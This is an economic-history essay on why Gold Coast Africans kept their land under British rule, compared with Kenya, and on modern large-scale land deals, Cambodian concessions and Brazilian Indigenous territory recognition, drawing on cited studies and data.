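Gold, rubber and timber first drew British firms inland. A firm that wanted land had to deal with a chief, who held unused land in trust for his community. Other chiefs might then claim the same land, so some firms paid for it several times. The firms turned to the Colonial Office for secure titles, as Phillips (1982) describes in *The Makeshift Settlement*, a thesis based on letters between colonial governors and London.

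The Crown Lands Bill of 1894 would have made all "waste lands" state property, a term vague enough to cover most of the forest. The government dropped it and in 1897 proposed a milder Public Lands Bill, under which the state would control public land without owning it. Public land would include all land without a clear individual owner, even if Africans lived on it or a chief claimed it. A special court would approve sales to Europeans, ensure that the chiefs had agreed and would receive a fair rent, and collect a 5 percent royalty on minerals, rubber and timber. Africans could apply for certificates of individual ownership.

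Officials said they wanted to protect Africans from "concession-mongers", according to *British Land Legislation in the Gold Coast*, but educated Africans did not believe them. Phillips thinks the main purpose was to help serious European investors by getting rid of speculators.

The bill's opponents got its text early, when a man named Cheetham gave a copy to J. W. de Graft Johnson, who showed it to other leading Africans (*British land policies in the Gold Coast and her relations with Asante*). In 1897 they founded the Aborigines' Rights Protection Society at Cape Coast, an alliance of chiefs, merchants and lawyers. One founder, John Mensah Sarbah, had become the first barrister from the Gold Coast ten years earlier, according to DACB, a biographical dictionary. The society's deputation left for London on 24 May 1898 (EAUMF's *The Aborigines Rights Protection Society delegation leaves for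 London*) and put its case to Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary. The government abandoned the bill.

The Chambers of Commerce in London, Liverpool and Manchester were also unenthusiastic about the bill, because firms could get land very cheaply from chiefs and did not want to pay a royalty. The Colonial Office largely satisfied them by halving the royalty, but the bill still failed. This suggests that African opposition mattered more, although officials had also backed down in 1894, before the society existed.

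### The cocoa boom

Gold Coast farmers began to export cocoa regularly in 1891. Exports rose from 1,000 tonnes in 1901 to 40,900 in 1911 and 311,100 in 1936 (Austin 2007, *Labour and land in Ghana, 1874-1939*). By 1910–11 the Gold Coast was the world's largest producer, and in the 1920s it grew more than half of the world's cocoa, according to Future Agricultures' *Cocoa Commercialisation in Ghana*. At the yields Austin cites, farmers would have needed 150,000 to 215,000 acres of mature trees for the 1911 crop and 1.1 to 1.6 million acres for the 1936 crop.

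The railway helped, as it did in Kenya. The line that reached the inland city of Kumasi in 1903 was meant to serve the gold mines. In its first year it charged about 11 pence to carry a ton one mile, while head porters charged 30 to 60 pence. Some farmers planted cocoa because they expected a railway.

Before cocoa, a farmer could usually get forest land for nothing or for a token payment. From about 1896, farmers from nearby districts with little suitable land began to buy forest in Akyem Abuakwa, a chiefdom north of the capital, Accra. Polly Hill, who studied Ghana's rural economy, interviewed farmers there around 1960 to reconstruct these purchases. The buyers formed groups, often paid over many years, and were soon buying land well before they needed it. Around the town of Nankese, six groups agreed to pay £3,397 for 3,206 acres between 1905 and 1907, or just over £1 an acre. According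 to Future Agricultures' summary of her work, colonial officials played almost no part in building the industry.

Customary holders made these sales as land values rose, and both buyers and sellers were African. Elsewhere, bans on selling had sometimes helped indigenous people keep their land. Gold Coast chiefs kept the right to sell, and some used it freely.

### Who lost within African society

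In Akyem Abuakwa, lesser chiefs rather than the paramount chief sold the land. Austin cites evidence that Britain's abolition of slavery in the colony in 1874 had left some chiefs in debt, which made them readier to sell. The forest was mostly uncultivated, so the first sales probably displaced few people, but they left later generations of the chiefs' subjects with less land to plant.

Further north, in the former Asante kingdom, chiefs mostly refused to sell land and leased it, typically for a third of the crop. The government allowed them to charge only "strangers", meaning farmers from outside the chief's own community, and in 1913 it cut the rent to a penny a year for each bearing tree. This did not always help the tenants. If a tree produces a pound of cocoa a year and cocoa sells at 4 pence a pound, a third of the crop is worth about 1.3 pence, so the penny rent is lower. At 2 pence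 a pound, a third is worth only 0.7 pence, and the tenant would have paid less under the old rent.

Farmers could also lose land through debt. A borrower often pledged his cocoa farm to a lender, who took it over until the borrower repaid the loan. If he defaulted, the farm might be auctioned.

Many of the people who planted the trees gained little from them at first. Austin argues that slaves, people held as security for debts, and subjects who owed labour to their chiefs did much of the early planting in Asante. Farm owners later used cocoa income to hire free workers, many of them from the northern savanna, where cocoa would not grow. In the year to March 1938, almost 102,000 migrant workers crossed south by ferry, two-thirds of them from French colonies.

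By the 1940s, some young men in Asante villages found that all the suitable land nearby was already planted. They had to work for a share of someone else's crop or move west to find new forest.

The claim that weak holders lose their land when it becomes valuable fits mineral land better. After the bill was defeated, the government passed the Concessions Ordinance of 1900, which left land with the chiefs but set up a court to examine leases to Europeans. The court generally approved any lease that nobody challenged. Speculators rented land for nominal sums, often without the paramount chief's consent, and resold the leases in England for £1,000 or more. By 1913 European claims still covered 12,000 square miles, about half of the colony.

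But these claims overstate what Africans lost, because most of the land was never mined. At the height of the gold boom of 1901–2, officials were registering more than 35 mining leases a week, while only one company was exporting gold. Africans could also go on farming leased land, but this protection covered only traditional farming, in which people moved from field to field. A district commissioner warned in 1910 that it did not cover cocoa farmers, whose trees stayed in one place.

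### Lever's plantations in Nigeria

The soap manufacturer William Lever, later Lord Leverhulme, wanted to produce palm oil on a large scale in West Africa. From 1907 his company sought 99-year monopolies on processing palm fruit within 20 miles of each of its mills, first in Sierra Leone and then in Nigeria and the Gold Coast. Rival traders objected because a monopoly would have let Lever undercut them. A law of 1912 allowed smaller monopolies in Sierra Leone and the Gold Coast, but talks over Southern Nigeria failed.

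After the First World War, plantations in Sumatra were expanding quickly, and Lever again pressed for plantations of his own. Sir Hugh Clifford, governor of Nigeria from 1919 to 1925, refused. He argued in 1920 that small farmers produced more cheaply and could expand faster, while European plantations would need either organised immigration or forced labour. Padmore (1938), an anti-colonial writer, says Clifford told Lever that any interference with land rights would cause a revolt, and that Lever then turned to the Belgian Congo and obtained 1.8 million acres. That order of events is doubtful, because Lever was already operating in the Congo by 1912.

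Some Europeans did farm in West Africa despite the refusal in Nigeria. By 1929 they had leased "various areas" there for agriculture, a minister told the House of Commons (Hansard (1929)). In 1930 the United Africa Company, the trading arm of Lever's business, started a plantation at Sapele in Nigeria. When it tried to expand into other provinces in 1936, the government stopped it for fear that farmers would become landless labourers.

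Lever's experience in Sierra Leone suggests that he might have struggled in Nigeria even with permission. He had a mill ready at Yonnibanna by 1914 and relied on local people to bring him palm fruit. Men usually gathered the fruit and women pressed it for oil. The mill paid 30 shillings for a ton of fruit. A ton of oil sold for £4 but took several tons of fruit to make, so the company thought people would earn more by gathering full time. But selling the fruit would have left the women without their usual work and the men with twice as much gathering to do. Too few people sold to the mill, and it closed in December 1915. Families who had their own palms could refuse the company's terms, so Lever concluded that he needed to control the land.

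### Why Africans kept the land

Gold Coast farmers may have kept their land partly because land was plentiful. Austin (2014), in *Vent for surplus or productivity breakthrough?*, agrees that cocoa brought underused land into use. This helps to explain why African farmers could expand for decades without displacing many of their neighbours. It does not explain why Europeans left the land alone, because New Zealand's South Island was even more thinly populated and the government bought nearly all of it.

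Disease explains the lack of settlers better than the lack of plantations. Malaria and yellow fever had killed so many Europeans in West Africa that few wanted to raise a family there, but a plantation needs only a few European managers. Portuguese planters were growing cocoa with forced labour on the malarial islands of São Tomé and Príncipe, and Lever set up plantations in the Congo. Some Europeans did plant cocoa in the Gold Coast, and *Mode of production or mode of cultivation* (Austin and Clarence-Smith, 1996) examines why they could not compete with African farmers. The historian A. G. Hopkins thought African farmers had lower costs and knew the local conditions better.

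British manufacturers also came to prefer African growers. Cadbury, the chocolate maker, faced a scandal in 1908 because it bought cocoa from the Portuguese islands, where planters treated workers as slaves. It turned to the Gold Coast, tried small plantations of its own, and decided it would rather buy from Africans. The British Cotton Growing Association reached the same conclusion. One of its members claimed in 1907 that Africans working for themselves were content with 2 pence a day, while hired workers expected between 6 pence and a shilling. He had an interest in saying so, but the firms' decisions suggest they believed it. Cadbury also gave money to the campaigner E. D. Morel, who wanted to keep European landowners out of West Africa.

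This may explain why nobody revived the 1897 bill once the land was worth more. It cannot explain the bill's defeat, because cocoa exports were still tiny then and the cotton association did not yet exist.

Phillips gives most weight to the weakness of the colonial government. Officials depended on chiefs to keep order and supply workers, and taking their land would have undermined the chiefs' authority. Plantations would also have needed workers, but families with land had little reason to work for wages, and officials did not think they could force enough people to work. Fear of unrest also blocked attempts to protect communal land. Around 1914, a London committee was considering whether governors should be able to stop Africans from selling or mortgaging land to each other. Clifford, then governor of the Gold Coast, warned that Africans would see this as an attack on their rights and stop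 trusting the government.

Phillips thinks the Aborigines' Rights Protection Society helped to stop the 1897 bill but had little to do with the later preference for African farming. Her evidence comes mainly from officials, who had reason to play down the influence of their critics. The Gambia gives her view some support, since it passed a similar law in 1896–97 and few European investors came. But that law posed little danger because few people wanted the land. The Gold Coast had gold and timber, so the bill would probably have mattered more there.

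The most likely explanation combines these causes. Chiefs and lawyers stopped the government from taking control of the land before anyone knew how much cocoa would be worth. By the time cocoa's value was clear, African farmers were producing so much that British firms and the government had little to gain from replacing them.

### The comparison with Kenya

| | Gold Coast | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
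| Europeans who wanted farms | Few settlers and a few companies | Settlers whom the governor had invited |
| Climate | Hot forest with malaria | Cool, healthy highlands |
| African opposition | Lobbied London before the bill became law | The Maasai sued after they had lost land |
| Freight for the railway | Cocoa from African farms | Settlers' crops, or so officials hoped |
| Who gained if Africans kept their land | Chocolate makers, traders, chiefs and the government | Few influential Europeans, since settlers wanted both land and workers |

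In the Gold Coast, African farmers supplied the kind of railway freight that Kenya's government wanted settlers to supply. The railways carried more than 83 percent of the cocoa crop in 1922–23, so the government would have risked its own income by disrupting the farms.

The Kikuyu were also more vulnerable because disease and famine had struck them just before the settlers arrived. Officials in both colonies described land as "waste", but the Gold Coast chiefs who claimed it had lawyers and allies in London to help them contest the description.

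Africans in Uganda also grew the export crop and lost little land to Europeans, though they had no society of barristers and sent no deputation to London. Like the Gold Coast, Uganda had powerful chiefs and few settlers. The comparison suggests that having few settlers mattered more than having lawyers, although the lawyers may still have been necessary in the Gold Coast, where companies wanted gold.

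The manager of the cotton association similarly warned in 1916 that a government could not both grant land to European planters and help Africans to farm for themselves, because successful African farmers would not work for the planters. He thought trying to do both was already causing trouble in British East Africa (now Kenya).

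## Farmland deals since 2007

Foreign companies left most Gold Coast farming to Africans because they saw little profit in doing it themselves. In 2007 and 2008 a sharp rise in food prices made farming abroad look more profitable. Harvests had been poor, oil was expensive, and the United States and Europe were subsidising biofuels made from crops. India, Vietnam and other exporters then restricted rice exports to protect their own consumers, and the world price of rice roughly tripled between late 2007 and the spring of 2008. The governments of countries that relied on imported food, such as the Gulf states, feared they might one day be unable to buy it, and some decided to grow it abroad. Investment funds joined them because they expected farmland to rise in value.

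Arezki, Deininger and Selod (2011), in *What Drives the Global “Land Rush”?*, added up the land that foreign investors wanted, according to press reports from 2008 and 2009. The total was 57.8 million hectares, of which 39.7 million were in sub-Saharan Africa. Farmers there had added about 1.8 million hectares of cropland a year since 1961, so investors wanted as much land as farmers would add in about 22 years at that rate. Food prices soon fell, but investors stayed interested. Many of them never planted a crop, and the most famous project ended before it had a lease.

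### The Madagascar project

In November 2008 the Financial Times reported that Daewoo Logistics, a South Korean company, had secured 1.3 million hectares of Madagascar for 99 years, an area equal to about half the country's cultivated land. The company planned to grow maize and palm oil, mainly for South Korea. It did not expect to pay rent, but promised jobs and several billion dollars of investment in roads, ports and other works. A company manager described the land as untouched.

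Until 2005, the law in Madagascar presumed that untitled land belonged to the state. A reform that year ended that presumption and let families get certificates from local offices for land they visibly occupied. By 2008 most families still had no certificate, and the reform did little for shared pasture.

The government said that it had only allowed Daewoo to look for suitable land. But critics already accused President Marc Ravalomanana of running the state for the benefit of his own food business, and he had closed a television station that belonged to Andry Rajoelina, the mayor of the capital. Rajoelina led mass protests from January 2009 and told the crowds that the president was giving ancestral land to foreigners. In February, guards shot dead more than two dozen people outside a presidential palace. Part of the army changed sides, and Ravalomanana gave up power in March. Rajoelina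 cancelled the project the next day.

People on the land therefore kept it, but mainly because of a struggle for power in the capital. The project was only one of several grievances against Ravalomanana and did not bring him down by itself. It might have failed even without the protests, since credit was scarce after the 2008 financial crisis and Daewoo Logistics went into court receivership in the summer of 2009.

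### How a lawful deal displaces people

If the project had gone ahead, it could have displaced families without anyone breaking the law. Alden Wily argues that investors and governments mainly want the forests, pastures and wetlands that communities hold in common. Such land usually has no houses or fields to prove that someone owns it.

Officials first decide that the land is unused, and may do so from maps that show a fallow field or a cattle route as empty. Arezki and colleagues used a similar map in their research. They counted land as available if it could grow a major crop without irrigation, lay outside forests and protected areas, was not under cultivation, and had fewer than 25 people per square kilometre. By this definition, sub-Saharan Africa had 201.5 million hectares available, where as many as 50 million people could have been living.

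Where the state holds the title, a ministry then has to sign for the land. In some countries a chief signs instead. In Ghana chiefs can lease customary land to companies, and in Zambia a chief has to consent before anyone can turn customary land into a registered lease. A chief who negotiates a deal for 10,000 hectares may collect the payment himself, as some Gold Coast chiefs did when they sold forest to cocoa farmers.

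The signature can also permanently change the land's legal status. In Tanzania, the government has to take land out of village control before leasing it to a foreign company. If the farm fails, the land does not automatically go back to the village. In Zambia, converting land to a lease also ends customary rights. People can therefore lose their land even if the investor never plants anything.

Finally, the residents may receive compensation, but many laws require payment for houses, trees and standing crops and not for the land, because the state already claims to own it. Suppose a family earns $300 a year from its fields and $100 from woodland it shares with its neighbours. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the land is worth $4,000 to the family. The company pays the family $1,000 for the standing crop and some fruit trees. If the land is worth $10,000 to the company, the transfer creates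 a gain of $6,000. The family loses $3,000, so its share of the gain is minus one-half.

This is legal extinction with partial compensation, but unlike English commoners with a legal right, the family gets no land in exchange.

In 2012 governments agreed voluntary guidelines on land tenure, partly in response to the land rush. The guidelines call on states to respect customary rights and to consult people before handing over their land. FAO, ILC and CIRAD count 71 countries that have since carried out some kind of land reform, 27 of which referred to the guidelines. But 30 to 40 percent of the 172 countries whose laws and policies they examined had adopted none of the guidelines' principles on matters such as customary rights and compensation. Practice may be worse than the law, since Lay, Anseeuw and colleagues (2021) found in *Taking stock of the global land rush* that consultation was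 usually scant and that people often lost land without consent or payment.

### Counting the deals

Lay and colleagues wrote their report for the Land Matrix, a public database that research institutes in Switzerland, France and Germany set up with the International Land Coalition and the German development agency GIZ. The partners began work on it in 2009 and published the first version in 2012. According to DataHub's *Land Deal Data*, their staff and regional partner organisations collect information from sources such as research papers, government records and company websites.

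The Land Matrix records land deals in low- and middle-income countries that transfer rights to at least 200 hectares and that the parties concluded after 2000 or are still negotiating. Usually, the deal must also involve land that could change from use by small farmers, community use or nature to commercial use. Before publishing a deal, the staff need at least one source, one investor's name and a figure for the deal's size. They treat a deal as concluded if they have credible reports of a signed contract or an oral agreement.

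In August 2020 the database held 1,865 foreign farm deals covering 33 million hectares, of which 1,560 deals covering 30 million hectares had been concluded. According to a Land Matrix press release, between 9 and 22 million of those hectares had not yet gone into production, so investors were farming between 8 and 21 million. The range is wide because nobody reports regularly on what happens to a farm after the contract is signed.

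The surge levelled off after 2010, and the deals added since 2013 covered only about 3 million hectares. Lay and colleagues suggest that investors had come to expect lower prices, while some governments had stopped granting land, limited sales to foreigners or reduced their support for biofuels. In July 2025 farm deals still covered a total of about 30 million hectares, according to *Large-scale land acquisitions for carbon offsetting* (Kubitza, Grislain and colleagues, 2025).

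By then investors also wanted land for carbon credits, which companies buy to make up for their own emissions. Kubitza and colleagues counted 183 such deals that had been concluded, covering 8.8 million hectares. Projects on 4.8 million of those hectares had registered with a body that certifies credits, and most of the rest were applying. Failed deals covered another 1.1 million hectares, though the records of failures are probably incomplete. Most of the 8.8 million hectares are forests that the investor promises to leave standing, so residents may stay but lose the right to clear fields or cut wood.

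The campaign group FIAN (2025) estimates that about 65 million hectares have changed hands in transnational deals since 2000. A 2026 report by FAO, ILC and CIRAD gives 26.7 million hectares of farmland, but this appears to be an old figure, since the Land Matrix published the same total in 2016.

| Source | What the figure covers | Million hectares |
|---|---|---|
| Arezki and colleagues | Farmland that foreign investors wanted, 2008–09 press reports | 57.8 |
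| Lay and colleagues | Foreign farm deals on record, August 2020 | 33 |
| Lay and colleagues | Concluded foreign farm deals, August 2020 | 30 |
| Land Matrix | Farmland in production, 2020 (by subtraction) | 8–21 |
| Kubitza and colleagues | Farm deals, July 2025 | About 30 |
| Kubitza and colleagues | Concluded carbon deals, July 2025 | 8.8 |
| FAO, ILC and CIRAD | Farm deals by foreign and large domestic investors since 2000 | 26.7 |
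| FIAN | Transnational deals since 2000 | About 65 |

In 2013 the economist Carlos Oya criticised the early databases for appearing more precise than their sources allowed. Their compilers relied heavily on press reports and mixed announcements with signed contracts and working farms. Campaigners and journalists then repeated the totals without mentioning these problems. Oya also thought that many researchers had set out to find dispossession, and that they needed long-term studies comparing places with and without large farms.

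Figures for Mozambique support his first point. The Land Matrix's 2012 report listed nearly 8 million hectares of farm deals there. According to Truthout's *Land grab update*, the database later showed only 500,000 hectares in 65 concluded deals. Investors had abandoned nine of these, covering nearly 100,000 hectares, and the Land Matrix could confirm production on just 21,000 hectares. Government records show 2.67 million hectares in 405 projects between 2004 and 2009, but they include domestic investors and may include forestry and other uses.

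The databases also miss some land. Lay and colleagues left domestic deals out of their totals because the records were too patchy. Official inventories from 2004 to 2009 show that nationals obtained 97 percent of the area in Nigeria's large deals, 78 percent in Sudan's and about half in Ethiopia's and Mozambique's, but foreigners obtained 93 percent in Liberia's. Domestic deals matter here because a family that loses its fields to a general or a politician from the capital has also lost land to a stronger party.

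Borras, Franco and colleagues (2022) object to leaving out failed deals, arguing in *The value of so-called 'failed' large-scale land acquisitions* that these also matter to the scope of the land rush. They might, since under the Tanzanian rules a village can lose title to its land even if the planned farm never opens. *Land grabs*, an article about a special issue of the journal *Globalizations*, goes further and says that even the highest early estimate, 250 million hectares, was too low. It also counts carbon projects and changes in land use that a deal causes elsewhere. That may be a fair measure of the effects of global demand, but it does not measure how much land customary holders lost.

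### Did investors prefer weak land rights?

Arezki and colleagues used the reports of 2008 and 2009 to study which countries attracted investors. They used a gravity model, which usually predicts more trade or investment between two countries if they are large and less if they are far apart. They counted the projects in more than 20,000 pairs of countries, each with a possible investor and a possible host. Most pairs had none, so they used a Poisson regression, a statistical method for counts that are often zero.

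Of the 464 projects, only 21 percent had started production, often on a smaller scale than the investor had announced. The median size was 40,000 hectares among the 203 projects whose size was known.

Some of the results are unsurprising. A host country twice as far from the investor as another attracted about a third fewer projects, while a past colonial tie roughly tripled the number. Investors tended to come from populous countries that imported a lot of food. They went to countries with plenty of good uncultivated land, and 10 percent more of this land was associated with about 5 percent more projects. Forest land made no clear difference.

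Arezki and colleagues measured tenure security using ratings from the French Development Agency. The ratings covered how secure people's land rights were, whether the state recognised rights without formal papers, whether it had a land policy, and how much conflict there was over land. They combined these into one index, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between countries as possible.

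Other things being equal, a country one standard deviation lower on this index attracted 33 percent more projects. Angola scores about that far below Brazil. The standard error is large, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a few percent to about 70 percent.

Other measures of the business climate mattered much less. The World Bank's ranking of how well countries protect investors had no clear effect. Countries with more corruption or political instability had slightly more projects, although the evidence was weak. Foreign investors generally prefer countries with a strong rule of law, so farmland seems to be an exception. The journal version of the study, Arezki, Deininger and Selod (2015), reaches the same conclusions about tenure security and the business climate.

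One possible reason is that large investors can defend their claims more easily where the state is weak. Some may also have preferred to deal with a government than to negotiate with villagers whose customs they did not understand.

The results for working farms are less clear. When Arezki and colleagues counted only projects in production, weak tenure was still associated with more projects in the comparison of country pairs, but in a simpler comparison of host countries, the effect was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant. They suggest that local people may have resisted projects where their rights were weak, or that some investors were only speculating. A real effect would also be harder to detect with so few working projects.

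The comparison between countries by Arezki and colleagues is some of the best evidence that modern investors seek out weak holders, but it cannot show that weak rights caused the deals. They say that this would take research on individual projects.

The index gives one score to a whole country, so it may not reflect land rights in the place where a deal happens. For example, a country might score low because herders in the north have only customary rights, while every investor buys land in the south from willing owners with registered deeds. The model would still link those projects to weak tenure.

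Cause and effect could also run the other way, because the index includes the level of conflict over land, and a few large deals could start conflicts that lower a country's score. Or weak tenure and investor interest could share a cause, such as plentiful land. Plentiful land attracts investors, and Demsetz would expect it to have given people little reason to define their rights precisely. Arezki and colleagues allowed for this by including the amount of suitable land in the model, but they could not measure everything that makes land seem easy to obtain, such as a minister's willingness to help investors.

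A stronger test would compare districts within one country that have similar soil and roads but different land rights. If weak rights attract investors, districts with customary rights should have received more projects after 2007 than districts with deeds, and their residents should have been paid less for their land.

### Gains for neighbouring farmers

Large farms may help the people around them by bringing roads, seed and fertiliser suppliers, buyers for crops and new methods to copy. Klaus Deininger and Fang Xia (2016) studied small farmers in Mozambique within 25 or 50 kilometres of new large farms. These farmers became more likely to use improved methods, inputs such as fertiliser, and animals for ploughing. But they did not cultivate more land or sell more of their crops, and their yields did not rise beyond what the new methods would explain. Deininger and Xia called the benefits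 modest.

Daniel Ali, Deininger and Anthony Harris found more benefits in Ethiopia, where they combined a census of large farms with 11 years of national surveys of small farmers. Small farmers near a large farm used more fertiliser and improved seed, had higher yields and coped better with bad years. These gains were limited to some crops, above all maize, and mostly to small farms close to a large farm growing the same crop. They found no increase in local jobs.

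World Bank economists helped write both studies, and the Bank has promoted investment in commercial farming. But Deininger also co-wrote the study that linked investors to weak land rights, so his results would be hard to dismiss as advocacy.

The studies provide less evidence about people who lost land. Suppose a new farm displaces 200 families, who each lose $300 a year, while 5,000 neighbouring families each gain $15 a year from better maize yields. The district is $15,000 a year better off overall, but the displaced families are much poorer. If they have moved to a town or another district, a survey of small farmers near the large farm may miss them and record only the gains.

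Lay and colleagues are more pessimistic. Drawing on the Land Matrix and a review of other research, they find that large deals have mostly not delivered what investors promised, that the jobs were usually few and temporary, and that the effect on small farmers depended on the crop and how the company did business. A mechanised grain farm needs few workers, unlike a settler's farm in colonial Kenya, so families who lose their land to it may not find jobs on it.

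Gains for neighbours also depend on the farm surviving. Arezki and colleagues cite an estimate that the Commonwealth Development Corporation, a well-funded and experienced British public investor, succeeded with only about 20 percent of its new farming ventures in developing countries. They add that a failing company may try to shift its losses onto local people.

They cite Peru as a better model. Its government auctioned 235,500 hectares of public land near the Pacific over about 15 years, after checking whether each bidder could farm it. The buyers invested almost $50 million and helped make the country a major exporter of fruit and vegetables. But much of Peru's coast is desert that nobody can farm without irrigation, so the auctions probably displaced fewer people than a similar scheme would in an African farming district.

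## Customary forest land in Cambodia and Brazil

Few governments gave plantation companies as large a share of their country as Cambodia's did. By the end of 2013 it had allocated 2.6 million hectares, or 14 percent of its land, according to a Forest Trends report summarised in Environmental Law Reporter's *Land Concessions Cause Deforestation in Cambodia*. Much of this was forest that villagers used by custom. Cattle, soy and gold were also making forest more valuable in the Brazilian Amazon, but Brazil's government recognises about 1.15 million square kilometres there, more than six times the area of Cambodia, as Indigenous land that nobody can legally buy.

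### Cambodia's land law and its concessions

The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, abolished private ownership of land. Later governments restored it, but most rural families still had no title when parliament passed a new land law in 2001. The law let people who had openly occupied a plot for the previous five years claim ownership, but gave no rights to those who moved onto land afterwards. Forest belonged to the state, so a family that collected resin or grazed buffalo there could not register the land it used.

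The law made an exception for indigenous minorities, most of whom live in the north-eastern highlands. They could apply for collective title to their land, including fallow fields, and outsiders could not acquire that land. But the procedure was slow, and the government issued the first titles only in 2011. Villagers from the Khmer majority could not apply.

The same law let the government lease state land to companies as economic land concessions, of up to 10,000 hectares and for up to 99 years. Rules issued in 2005 required officials to consult residents and settle their claims before signing a contract, but they often did neither. Companies could also get round the size limit. In 2006 two firms linked to the same ruling-party senator received neighbouring sugar concessions in Koh Kong province, together covering almost 20,000 hectares. Villagers said the firms had bulldozed their fields.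 The European Union let Cambodian sugar in duty-free under a scheme meant to help the poorest countries, which made the land more valuable to the exporter.

### Rubber prices and forest clearing

Grogan, Pflugmacher and colleagues (2019), in *Unravelling the link between global rubber price and tropical deforestation in Cambodia*, used satellite images to find where rubber trees had replaced forest. Between 2001 and 2015, Cambodia lost 23.5 percent of its forest, and about 23 percent of the cleared area became rubber plantations. The area converted to rubber each year followed the world rubber price with a delay of eight to nine months and a correlation of 0.93.

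This is some of the most direct evidence that a rising price led companies to take over forest, but it rests on fifteen yearly figures covering one long boom and one slump. Anything else that rose until about 2011 and then fell would also have matched the price. Rubber trees also produce no latex for their first six or seven years, so planters were responding to a price they might never receive. Some companies may not have been interested in rubber. Tucker (2015) reports in *Lifting the Veil* that companies were using concessions to get round forest law and sell the timber, whether or not they meant to plant anything.

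A second study, *Accelerated deforestation driven by large-scale land acquisitions in Cambodia* (Davis, Yu and colleagues, 2015), compared land inside concessions with similar land outside them and found that forest disappeared 29 to 105 percent faster inside. Most of the clearing took place after the company had signed its contract, which makes it less likely that officials had leased out land that was already losing its trees. It made no difference whether the investor was Cambodian or foreign.

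Concessions were one of several causes of clearing. Hayward and Diepart (2021), in *Deforestation in Cambodia*, put total forest loss at 27,000 square kilometres between 2001 and 2019, and discuss illegal logging and the spread of small farms as well as concessions. Many of these farmers were poor families who had moved to the forest because they had too little land at home. If they had arrived after 2001, the law gave them no claim to their fields, and a company could have them removed without compensation. They were weak holders too, although they had no long-standing custom to appeal to.

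The families who lost land are much harder to count than the trees. The Cambodian human rights group LICADHO estimated in 2014 that land conflicts had affected more than half a million people since 2000. This figure includes people in conflicts unrelated to concessions, and some who kept their land. Xi Jiao, Carsten Smith-Hall and Ida Theilade surveyed about 600 rural households for a study published in 2015, and concluded that concessions had reduced families' incomes, including their income from the forest. Their survey covered only a few communities and would have missed families who had already moved away.

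### The moratorium and the student surveyors

In May 2012 Prime Minister Hun Sen suspended new concessions and ordered a review of the existing ones. He then sent about 2,000 student volunteers to measure the plots families were farming, including some inside concessions and state forest, so that officials could issue titles. The students measured hundreds of thousands of plots before the election of July 2013.

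The campaign gave many families firmer rights on land that had become more valuable, as Demsetz would expect and contrary to the claim about weak holders. But the volunteers generally avoided disputed land, so the families who most needed a title to resist a company were the least likely to get one. In the north-east, some indigenous communities were pressured to give up their applications for collective title and accept individual plots, which their members could sell.

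The moratorium is also weak evidence that the government had decided to protect villagers. The rubber price had peaked in early 2011 and was falling, so companies would probably have asked for less land anyway, and Hun Sen faced an election.

### How Brazil recognises an Indigenous territory

Brazil's constitution of 1988 recognises Indigenous peoples' original right to their land, but a territory gets full legal protection only after four steps. Anthropologists first study where its boundaries lie. Funai, the federal agency for Indigenous peoples, then approves the study, and the minister of justice declares the boundaries. In the last step, the president signs a decree and officials record the territory in the national land registry.

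In Brazil, the federal government remains the owner of the land. The community receives permanent possession and the exclusive use of the soil, rivers and lakes, while minerals underground belong to the state. Outsiders may extract resources only after the communities and Congress have been consulted. The title is collective and the constitution forbids any sale, so members cannot sell individual shares the way Māori owners could under the titles that broke up their land.

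Brazil's constitution gave the government until 1993 to mark out Indigenous territories. By then it had not begun the process for most of the 532 territories. The last stage alone can take many years, and some territories have waited since the 1990s for the president's signature.

Delay gives outsiders a reason to clear forest. Baragwanath, Bayi and Shinde (2023), in *Collective property rights lead to secondary forest growth in the Brazilian Amazon*, explain that third parties can contest a territory until the president signs the decree. Someone who has cleared land there and put cattle on it can claim to be using it productively and to have something to lose. After the president signs, clearing no longer helps them win the land.

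### Comparing forest on either side of a border

Baragwanath and Bayi (2020), in *Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, tested whether full recognition reduces clearing. They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing small squares of forest just inside a territory's border with squares just outside it, where the soil, rainfall and distance to market should be much the same. Comparing Indigenous land with other land in general would be misleading, because many territories are far from roads and farms. They made the border comparison for 1982 to 2016, both before and after the president's decree, and repeated it for territories that had never received one.

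Being on the Indigenous side of a boundary made little difference to clearing until the president approved the territory by decree. The Hoover Institution's *Stronger Property Rights Slow Deforestation in the Amazon* (2025), a summary co-written by Baragwanath and Bayi, reports that clearing fell by 2 percentage points, from a base of 3 percent, in the five years after the decree. The fall was only 0.2 points in territories that the minister had declared but the president had not yet approved. Territories that never received the president's approval showed no change.

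Baragwanath and Bayi found no sign that presidents favored territories where clearing was already falling. The number of decrees varied from 0 to 70 a year without a clear pattern, and clearing in a territory did not predict when it would get its decree.

There are three reasons for caution about the size of the effect. First, recognition may push loggers across the border. Suppose both sides have the same area of forest and lose 3 percent of it each year, and that after the decree a third of the clearing inside the territory moves outside. The rate then falls to 2 percent inside and rises to 4 percent outside. The border comparison shows a gap of 2 points, although the rate inside has fallen by only 1 point and total clearing in the region has not changed.

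Second, the land on the two sides differs somewhat. According to the supplement to the 2023 study, which used the same method, squares just inside recognised territories were about 8 kilometres further from a road and had fewer people than squares just outside. When Baragwanath and colleagues allowed for population and night-time lights, the effect was somewhat smaller but still clear.

The third is the measure of clearing. The base of 3 percent a year is high. Brazil's official maps show a loss of less than half a percent across the Amazon in 2021, the worst year in more than a decade. Land near a border may be under more pressure than average, but the study also counted any increase in forest cover as zero. If a square is 80 percent forest throughout and the satellite readings are 80, 77 and 80 percent in successive years, the method records a loss of 3 points and no gain. Such errors should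 largely cancel out if they are equally common on both sides of the border, but they make the 3 percent and the "two-thirds" reduction less reliable than the finding that clearing fell.

Clearing is also only an indirect sign that people are losing their land. Residents themselves clear forest for villages and fields. Miners can poison a river and drive a village away while cutting few trees, and a logging company that takes only the most valuable trees may leave a forest that looks intact from space. Regrowth may be a better sign that outsiders have left. The 2023 study found that previously cleared land in recognised territories was 2 or 5 percentage points more likely to return to forest, depending on the method.

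### Why other studies found smaller effects

Researchers have since reached very different conclusions about recognition, partly because they studied different land.

| Study | Area and years | What it compares | Effect of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baragwanath and Bayi | Amazon, 1982–2016 | Land on either side of borders, before and after | Clearing near the border falls by about two-thirds |
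| BenYishay and colleagues | Amazon, 1982–2014 | Similar communities, and earlier and later recognition | None |
| Duarte and colleagues | Amazon, 1985–2020 | Territories and unprotected land | Less clearing at every stage |
| Benzeev and colleagues | Atlantic Forest | Recognised and unrecognised territories | 0.77 percent more forest a year |
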